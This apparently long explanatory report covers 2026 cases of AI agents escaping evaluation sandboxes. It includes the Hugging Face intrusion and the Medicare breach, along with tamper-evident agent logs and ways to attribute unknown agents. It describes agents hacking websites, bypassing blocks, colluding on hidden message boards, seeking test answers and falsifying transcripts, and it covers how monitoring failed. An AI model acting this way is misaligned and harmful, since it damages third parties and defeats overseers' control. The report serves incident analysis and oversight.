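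For 72 days, Anthropic and the police website each held a record of the same act, and nobody connected the two. A trace identifier would have given the police something to ask Anthropic about, but they were unlikely to ask about a message in a spam folder.

| Incident | Action | Detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth cybersecurity incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days |
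| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days, plus 9 until the police knew |

All of these delays are longer than the 30 days that AI companies often keep customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic could investigate because it had kept its evaluation transcripts for longer. If the Philadelphia agent had belonged to a customer whose only record was a 30-day log at the developer, the developer would have deleted the text six weeks before anyone thought to look for it.

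The quickest response in any of these cases came from an outside service, PyPI, a public registry of software for the Python programming language. PyPI automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 published it, but 15 real systems had already run the package.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the Philadelphia tip with other cases of "minimal real-world impact", several of them on government websites. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and that the company expects to disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts.

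### Hash chains

A record is not fully reliable if someone could have changed it before it was read. Tamper-evident logs use a cryptographic hash function to reveal such changes. The function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

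In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that works this way. If rₙ is the n-th record, H is the hash function and pₙ is the hash stored in that record, then

pₙ = H(rₙ₋₁).

Each record stores a hash of the whole previous record, including the hash stored there, so it depends on all the earlier ones. The first record has no predecessor, so its hash field is empty. Before hashing, the software arranges each record in a standard layout so that any two programs compute the same hash for it.

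Suppose record 1 is "opened the city's page", record 2 is "reported a cracked supporting wall" and record 3 is "closed the complaint". Someone at the software firm later changes record 2 to "reported a noise". Record 2's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3. To hide this, the person has to replace the hash stored in record 3, which changes record 3's own hash and creates a mismatch in record 4, and so on to the end of the log.

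A computer can recompute the hashes very quickly, so the chain offers little protection against somebody who controls the entire file, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash. If the firm had sent its latest hash to another company at 04:00, a comparison would reveal any later change to entries made before then.

Tampering is hardest to detect at the end of a chain. The last record has no successor, so changing it creates no mismatch, and deleting the last ten records leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. Sharif recommends, but does not require, ending each session with a record that includes a hash of all the others. An agent that crashes may not be able to write that record. Digital signatures help against intruders who lack the signing key, but not against a key holder who alters the log.

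### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a long hash chain is slow because an auditor who holds only the newest hash needs every record after that entry. For the first entry in a log of a billion one-kilobyte records, that is about a terabyte, and the auditor would see a lot of other customers' activity.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves both problems by combining hashes in pairs. Take four entries, a, b, c and d, and write ‖ for joining two strings:

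h₁ = H(H(a) ‖ H(b))

h₂ = H(H(c) ‖ H(d))

root = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

The log's operator publishes the root. To prove later that c is in the log, the operator gives the auditor c, H(d) and h₁. The auditor hashes c, joins the result to H(d) and hashes again to get h₂, then joins h₁ to h₂ and hashes once more. If the result equals the published root, c was in the log when the operator published the root. The auditor does not see a, b or d, only hashes derived from them. To pass off a different entry as c, the operator would need to find two inputs with the same hash at some step of this calculation.

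Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. For a log of a billion entries, the proof contains 30, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 960 bytes, less than a one-kilobyte record from the log.

The operator can also prove that the log has only grown. If four new entries bring the total to eight, and h₃ is the combined hash of the new ones, then

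new root = H(old root ‖ h₃).

An auditor who kept the old root needs only h₃ to check this, and can then be sure that the first four entries are unchanged. Less convenient tree sizes require a few more hashes.

### False entries, missing entries and outside witnesses

A Merkle tree can show only that nobody has changed an entry since the operator published the root. It cannot show that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If the agent's log contained the false entry "supporting wall cracked", the tree would preserve it, and an event that nobody entered would leave no gap. The operator can also rewrite entries until it publishes a root that covers them, so an operator that publishes once a day has up to a day to change an entry.

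A dishonest operator could also keep two trees and show one to an auditor and the other to a customer. Each tree would pass every check on its own. Outside witnesses can expose this by collecting and comparing the published roots, unless the operator controls every witness. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several independent logs for this reason. Each log returns a signed receipt, so nobody can plausibly deny afterward that the record existed.

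Missing entries are harder to deal with. One approach is to route the agent's tool calls to the outside world through a gateway, which forwards each call only after recording it in storage that the agent cannot reach. Every outside action then leaves an entry, provided the agent has no other way out. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, there was an open connection that neither the company nor its partner knew about.

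Sharif's current version requires some records to be made in advance. If the software refuses an action or refers it to a person, it must record that decision before the action could have taken place. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a record must precede any action that changes something outside the agent. Sharif argues that a log written afterwards can document what happened but cannot prove that a check took place first. However, the software itself labels its records as written before or after the action, so a careless or dishonest operator could mislabel them. A timestamp from an independent authority makes this harder. If it is earlier than the time in the outside service's log, the record was made before the action.

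The outside service's log is also the best check for omissions. If the city holds a form that does not appear in the software firm's log, the firm's log is incomplete. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if the service refuses to keep records or if every party colludes.

### The IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Several people have submitted drafts to it on audit records for agents, including an architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz and a format by Sharif, but none of these drafts is a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and each version expires after six months unless the author updates it. The IETF describes drafts as inappropriate to cite except as work in progress.

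The proposals differ mainly in who is trusted to write and keep the record. Sharif lets an agent record its own activity, but if other software writes a record, the record must name that software. Hood (2026) has the platform that operates the log sign each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own history, though this does not prevent misconduct by the platform's owner. Emirdag (2026) objects that operators can alter any log they control, and would have independent parties hold the evidence. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, focuses on the package of records that a company would give a regulator.

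Independent custody of logs is difficult when a machine has no outside connection. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a compact tamper-evident format for AI systems and robots with little spare computing power and no access to an outside witness. The format would suit air-gapped installations where an organisation holds the only copy of its logs. But until someone takes a hash of the log off site, whoever controls the machine could still rebuild the whole log without detection.

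| Draft | Main contribution | Date of version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Linked records from user, agent and service | May 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Sharif | Detailed log format with a hash chain | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
| Hood | Entries signed by the log's operator | May 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Emirdag | Evidence in independent custody | April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
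| Sato | Session records and a package for regulators | 24 May 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Sparysh and Verteletskyi | Records for disconnected machines | 3 September 2026 | 7 March 2027 |

By early December 2026, only the drafts by Sharif and by Sparysh and Verteletskyi had not expired. The IETF has not necessarily rejected the other four, because an expired draft can return in a new version. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft reflects the author's intention. The IETF's status page for the first version listed no responsible area director, the official who would normally take a draft forward. That version accepted logs written entirely after the fact, and Sharif added the rules on advance recording after comments from people implementing the format.

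Sharif's format is the most detailed of these proposals, but it still has gaps that would matter in the restaurant case. Each record must give the version of the agent software but need not name the model. To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of a tool call's parameters instead of the parameters. An auditor who obtained the city's copy of the form could hash it and confirm that it matched the agent's record, if the software firm could reproduce the original layout exactly, including spaces. Without the city's copy, the auditor could not tell from the log what the agent had reported. Hashing also doesn't fully protect privacy, because anyone who suspects that a hash conceals a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches.

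## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

For nine days in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate records of the same intrusion without realising it. Agents in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations had got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. The two companies' records shared details, including stolen credentials, but nobody had compared them. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

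The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a server on OpenAI's research network that holds copies of software packages. They found ways to reach the internet through this server and to leave messages on it for one another.

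| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | – | Alert about scanning inside the research network; the run continues |
| 5 July | – | Alert after an outage; responders find a break-in on Artifactory |
| 6–7 July | – | Rebuilt Artifactory goes online; evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in; Hugging Face shuts them out on the 13th | Detects nothing |
| 16 July | Announces an intrusion by unknown agents | – |
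| 17 July | – | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | – | Alert about activity in its own systems; responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| 21 July | – | Discloses its role |

### What Hugging Face could see

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model had powered the agents and named no operator. It considered two possibilities: a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model.

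Neither was right. OpenAI was running the agents itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the agents' transcripts conducted at OpenAI for the evaluator METR, estimates that about 95 per cent of them used a research model that OpenAI had never released. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. An outsider would have had trouble recognising the research model from its style, because few of OpenAI's staff had ever used it. Hugging Face noticed that the agents' software looked like a framework for security research, which was close to the truth.

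Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), so anyone reading the log in order would have spent most of the time on failed actions.

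Much of this log came from a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a compute provider, had left open to the internet, and they used it as a base for the attack. While Hugging Face was removing the agents from its systems, it retrieved some of their logs from this sandbox. It then matched the commands in those logs with events in its own systems. The total of 17,600 therefore counts only what Hugging Face could recover, and without the sandbox it would have had far less evidence.

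The same sandbox hid where the attack came from. Anyone who traced the attack by its network address would have reached Modal's customer, who was another victim. Some agents contacted Hugging Face from OpenAI's network. Wijk and colleagues write that on 10 July the site rejected a few of them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so its machines presumably contacted the site all the time.

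Hugging Face used AI to read the log, and estimated that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Even a good log from the victim's side did not show how many agents were involved. The July timeline describes the intruder as "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part. When hundreds of runs share tools, stolen credentials and a base of operations, they can look like one attacker.

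Motive was also hard to judge from outside. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither suggests that the agents meant to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

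### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had its first good chance to stop the agents two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff had identified the right evaluation but didn't think the activity was serious, and they advised that there was no need to stop the run.

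Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had let the agents in. The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer the same day.

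Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached an outside website through the new server. By that afternoon they had another message board. OpenAI had repaired the server much as it would after any break-in, but then gave similar agents the same test and another copy of the same software.

The agents obtained the first internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first command on its servers that afternoon. OpenAI noticed nothing that week. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July, going by a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The later technical report gives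 the 17th.)

By then OpenAI had known for 12 days about the break-in on its own server, and Hugging Face had said publicly that the attackers seemed to be using security-research software. The announcement contained nothing specific to OpenAI, and many other customers were probably asking the same question, so the connection between the two facts was harder to see then than it is now.

The alert that finally led to the source of the intrusion came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned unusual requests by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but they still had no reason to connect the activity to Hugging Face.

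OpenAI writes that these attacks on its infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. It therefore discovered the earlier break-in while investigating the later, separate attacks. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the break-in, or Hugging Face might have had to trace it alone.

### The match on 20 July

While investigating the new alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside storage platform, which the technical report calls "Organization 1". The account belonged to a user of the platform whose credential had leaked. OpenAI arranged to preserve the files before removing them from public view, which mattered because they included credentials for Hugging Face.

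OpenAI asked Hugging Face to rotate the credentials, which means replacing them so that the old ones stop working. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its response to the intrusion. It also said its investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

These three pieces of evidence are not equally strong. OpenAI says the shared credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident, which is about right. Two intruders can have the same credentials, especially if those credentials have leaked, and the agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset where anyone could have found them. The storage account has the same weakness as evidence, since its credential was in a public archive.

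The hostname is better evidence because it identified a server in OpenAI's research environment, which an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use. Someone planting it to incriminate OpenAI would also have had to use the same storage account and steal the same credentials as OpenAI's agents, in the same week. OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, which it could now search for the attack itself.

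Hugging Face may have had the hostname for some days without knowing what it meant. The technical report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found it, and outsiders often don't recognise the internal name of a company's server. OpenAI would have recognised it at once but had no reason to ask. Chocron and colleagues describe this split in the evidence.

If Hugging Face already had the hostname and the name of the storage account on 16 July, publishing them might have saved several days. But victims often withhold such details because publishing them can alert the attacker or expose other victims. Sending them privately to the large AI developers would have avoided most of that risk, but Hugging Face did not know that a developer was involved.

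OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection the same day and announced it publicly on 21 July. Although OpenAI had full access to its own systems, it took until 29 July, nine days after the match, to find and shut down every version of the models it wanted to stop. By 23 July, its staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they then found another version that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

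### Why it took OpenAI so long

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared an Artifactory credential, so it could not show which agent had left a message there. Sharing the credential worked against one purpose of the sandbox, since OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that its sandbox controls were supposed to address.

It is less clear how much the shared credential delayed the responders. The June responders still connected the scanning to the right evaluation, and the technical report does not attribute any particular delay to the credential. It would have mattered more for finding individual runs, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in the rebuild. According to Willison, the agents' next message board used a part of Artifactory that did not require a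 login.

The second cause was a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had focused it on employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research workloads such as these evaluations. The agents' behavior would have been easy to flag. For example, Wijk and colleagues quote one that wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" just after finding the other agents' messages.

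The most avoidable cause was that people who knew about the message board did not make its importance clear to the people in charge. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier version of the board, and had also seen some forbidden internet access. The responders of 27 June had found the board too. OpenAI concedes that when it rebuilt the server in early July, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders saw a compromised server and missed the larger problem, which was that agents in separate runs were working together. Better logs would not have fixed this, because staff had already read the relevant information.

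### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI states that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the technical report does not give the monitors' false alarm rate.

The claim is still plausible, because there was plenty of activity to detect in the two days before the break-in. The agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July, and more than 50 of them exchanged over a thousand messages within hours of starting their main board that night.

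It is harder to know how the security team would have responded to the page. The 27 June alert also came in time, but the staff who handled it let the run continue. A monitor can also assess only the record it receives. OpenAI found that agents had tried to falsify their transcripts, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, though all those they saw were small and obvious tests. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the records.

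### Gaps in the two reconstructions

OpenAI and METR give different impressions of what survived the 6 July rebuild. OpenAI writes that it took the old server offline and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that the switch to a new server wiped the cache and erased all the messages on the board. Willison, summarizing the Black Hat talk, also writes that OpenAI deleted the messages.

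Both accounts could be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one's disks. Or the preserved storage may not have included the messages. The technical report quotes a message from 12 May and gives the times of several events on the board in June, so some of the content survived, perhaps only in the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read it.

The missing period includes the alert of 27 June. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the rebuild and no messages from the ten days before it. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. Without that material, an outsider cannot judge how alarming the board already looked when the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

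Others have since found evidence that neither company had described. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* presented more than 80,000 pieces of attack code reassembled from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what its own investigation had found. The company had not known about this collection of links, which had been open to anyone for over two months.

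An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, also traced activity on Hugging Face back to 13 May. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the site, apparently to test it. There was no evidence that the agents got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, and its technical report describes an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file. Researchers who reviewed the new evidence told Reuters that the activity went further than that description.

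### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and intends to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. The monitoring also covers the model's actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

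Several changes should make it easier to tell which agent did what. OpenAI is setting a minimum standard for monitoring accounts, network traffic and administrative actions across its research systems, and is adding sensors to individual machines. It is also building a tool that can find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. The tool will work only if OpenAI keeps an accurate record of what each workload is. The company has also removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran.

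A new escalation procedure addresses the failure to pass on what staff knew. It will make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, and will specify which teams must take part, who can stop a run, and who coordinates notices to outsiders the agents have affected.

These changes improve what OpenAI can see, but a company in Hugging Face's position would still have no direct way to recognise an OpenAI agent. None of the announced changes attaches an identifier to the agents' outgoing traffic or lets outsiders check a suspicious hostname. OpenAI is relying mainly on keeping such agents off the internet, and if one gets out again, the victim will depend on OpenAI to notice.

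## Identifying an unknown agent from public traces

People outside the AI companies cannot read transcripts, so they have to identify agents from what the agents leave on websites. In early September 2026, independent researchers whom Fortune (2026) calls the Nightingale collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It presents about 18,000 posts that agents had left on DSE wiki, a German-language site with only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to trade answers. They said they were OpenAI's, and OpenAI later confirmed this.

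Volunteers soon found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents had used and the phrases they repeated. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), his group of volunteers linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a few posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

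Reuters was more definite about the operator. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) cited six independent investigations that put the number of further sites used by OpenAI's agents at more than ten. These included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. Satter and Seetharaman noted that the investigators' counts differed and that Reuters could not verify each claim. Reuters and Axios may also have counted different sites.

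### Network addresses and browser names

Websites normally log each visitor's network address. Some investigators who spoke to Reuters traced the agents to addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies also use Azure, so this is weak evidence on its own.

The address may also belong to an intermediary, as it did in the Hugging Face intrusion. In several other cases, agents sent their requests through public web services. Two of these services, urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt, publish much of what they process. Urlquery.net opens web addresses that people submit and reports what it finds, and Arquivo.pt is a Portuguese web archive. Much of the public evidence about agents in 2026 comes from their records.

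A visitor's software also sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser or crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically). The sender can write anything there. GreyNoise, a security company, compared the addresses of visitors that used the names of AI companies' crawlers with the address lists that those companies publish. PPC Land reports that 824 addresses falsely used the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, while searching for files containing credentials, so a website owner who trusted the string would have blamed Anthropic.

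In the same period, thousands of sessions under the ClaudeBot name did come from Anthropic's published addresses, so the lists are a good test for crawlers. They are little help in identifying an escaped test agent, because a company has no reason to list the addresses of a sandbox that should have no internet access. Cryptographic signatures on requests would be much harder to forge than a name, but they would identify only the agents whose operators chose to use them.

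### Account names, credentials and writing style

One agent tried to register with the US Bureau of Economic Analysis as "OpenAI Research", according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. That name doesn't establish who ran the agent, because anyone can type it into a form. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that an agent in one of its own evaluations had created fake online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer.

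Shared credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations in July, but credentials are weaker evidence once they have leaked. TechRadar describes an agent that tried exposed keys on the US Census Bureau's site.

The date of a trace affects how far to trust a name or phrase in it as evidence of who wrote it. In June, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents were posting on wikis, so an impostor would have had little reason to imitate them. Since September, anyone has been able to download the wiki posts and copy the names and style used in them.

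Agents can also be wrong about which model they are. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) investigated a large group of agents that tried to answer questions about places in China between 28 September and 8 October. Some called themselves Claude, which the investigators think was probably a mistake. A model can pick up another model's name by training on text the other model wrote.

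The technical evidence pointed instead to Tencent. The agents' code ran in a sandbox on Tencent's cloud, and the sandbox was consistent with the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of AI models. The agents' calendars also suggested an East Asian time zone. Tencent rents machines to other companies, so the cloud alone would not identify it as the operator, and many people share that time zone. The match with Hunyuan's infrastructure is the most specific clue, but it is an inference from outside, and it is better evidence of the likely operator than of the model.

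Statistical tests can compare a model's outputs with those of known models, but people investigating a website may have only a few short messages.

### The task and its timing

An agent's queries can reveal the question it is trying to answer. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, and several other organisations used this in two reports on the records of urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt.

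For the first report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The scans ran from November 2025 to September 2026, though the evidence from before March is weaker. The scans included three attempts to break into public data services, none of which appears to have succeeded. The agents had ordinary research tasks and turned to hacking after other ways of getting the data failed.

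Cable and colleagues linked two of those attempts to the agents on the German wiki by their targets, tactics and timing. The most persuasive evidence is that thousands of similar requests to urlquery.net stopped almost entirely on the same day as the wiki posts. If urlquery.net had blocked the agents, the posts would probably have continued. A simultaneous drop on two unrelated sites suggests that one operator stopped both. The drop also fits collusion.wiki's account, in which activity plummeted a day after OpenAI employees found out. Overlap in time alone would be much weaker evidence, since many companies test agents in any given week.

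The second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The requests were for reports of race-related bullying in four particular states during the 2017–18 school year. They match question 250 of DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google. The question asks which of those states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of victims.

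The match is very good evidence of the task but poor evidence of the operator, because any company can run a public benchmark. The better clue is that more than 10,000 requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those used the parameters needed for the question. (The same letters also stand for the Open Archives Initiative, a standard for sharing library records, but that has no obvious connection with school statistics.)

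| Date (2026) | Target or task | Conclusion about who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | Not tied to the wiki agents |
| 28 May | Data USA, a statistics site | Linked to OpenAI |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada, 899 requests about divorces in 1905–1911 | Similar to OpenAI's agents, but not confidently attributed |
| 17 June | US Department of Education | Tags point to OpenAI |
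| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Linked to OpenAI |
| Published 4 October | Exam question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner | Model and operator unknown |
| Published 14 October | Searches of historical newspapers | Model and operator unknown |
| Published 14 October | Public benchmark runs | MiniMax, GLM and Grok models |

Volunteers investigated the last three cases, which are listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. In the Garner case, they knew the question came from Humanity's Last Exam but still could not name a model or an operator. The benchmark case shows that agents built on other developers' models also try to get around websites' restrictions when looking for answers. One of the models was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran in July. Its weights are open, so identifying the model does little to identify the operator.

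### How much a shared behaviour proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a clue should change an investigator's mind. Let O mean that a certain operator ran the agent, and B that the agent showed a certain behaviour, such as an unusual way of naming itself. Then

P(O | B) = P(B | O) P(O) / [P(B | O) P(O) + P(B | not O) P(not O)].

Suppose that 90 per cent of this operator's agents show the behaviour, but only 5 per cent of everyone else's do. Suppose also that, before looking at the behaviour, the investigator put the chance that the agent was this operator's at 20 per cent. Then

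P(O | B) = 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82 per cent.

If 200 of 1,000 agents belong to the operator, and the behaviour appears in 180 of those and in 40 of the other 800, then 180 of the 220 agents that show it are the operator's.

The result depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is among other operators' agents. If those agents copy it, perhaps because they have read the same published posts, the 5 per cent might rise to 30. The behaviour would then appear in 240 of the other 800 agents, and the probability would fall to 180 / 420, or about 43 per cent.

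Open weights have a similar effect. Suppose the behaviour comes from a model that all the operator's agents run, and half of the other 800 agents run a downloaded copy of it. The behaviour then appears in 360 of those 400 and in 20 of the remaining 400. The chance that an agent with this behaviour belongs to the operator is 180 / 560, or about 32 per cent, while the chance that it runs the model is 540 / 560, or about 96 per cent. The behaviour can therefore be much stronger evidence of which model an agent runs than of who operates it. If every agent ran the model, the behaviour would not help identify the operator, and the chance that the agent belongs to the operator would stay at 20 per cent.

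The result also depends on the starting estimate, or prior. With a prior of 2 per cent instead of 20, the original figures give a probability of only about 27 per cent. An investigator who finds a strange post on a wiki where OpenAI has already confirmed its agents were active can reasonably use a much higher prior than one who finds it on an unrelated site.

A second clue with the same percentages would raise 82 per cent to almost 99, but only if the two clues are independent. Shared targets and shared tactics are often not independent. Two companies that run the same benchmark will send their agents to the same websites, where the agents meet the same obstacles and may well respond in similar ways. An investigator who counts the shared targets and tactics as two independent clues will be too confident.

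In practice, investigators rarely have such exact percentages. To measure the 5 per cent, they would need a labelled sample of other operators' agents, and most agents on the open web have no reliable label.

### Missing records

Investigators may not be able to establish what agents obtained, even when they know whose agents they are. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) describes a 48-hour study by the security firm Asymmetric Security, which used only public data on the activity of suspected OpenAI agents between March and September. The study found that agents had reached staging environments (test versions of websites) and had probed the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

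As far as is known, the data that agents retrieved from the staging environments was already public. But some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so access to sensitive data could not be ruled out.

Cable and colleagues found no case in their datasets in which agents obtained non-public information. The two findings are compatible. Cable and colleagues also acknowledge that their records are incomplete because urlquery.net allows private scans that outsiders cannot see. The wiki's records are incomplete too. It did not save very short edits, so some deleted pages are lost.

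### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows what public records can miss. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI was using an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

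Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The portal holds statistics on topics such as spending, and Albanese said no personal information was believed to be involved.

OpenAI identified the agent from its own records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of documents that the government released to parliament. The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed billions of old evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

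OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling the government. On 10 September it emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for reports of security flaws. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day. The prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

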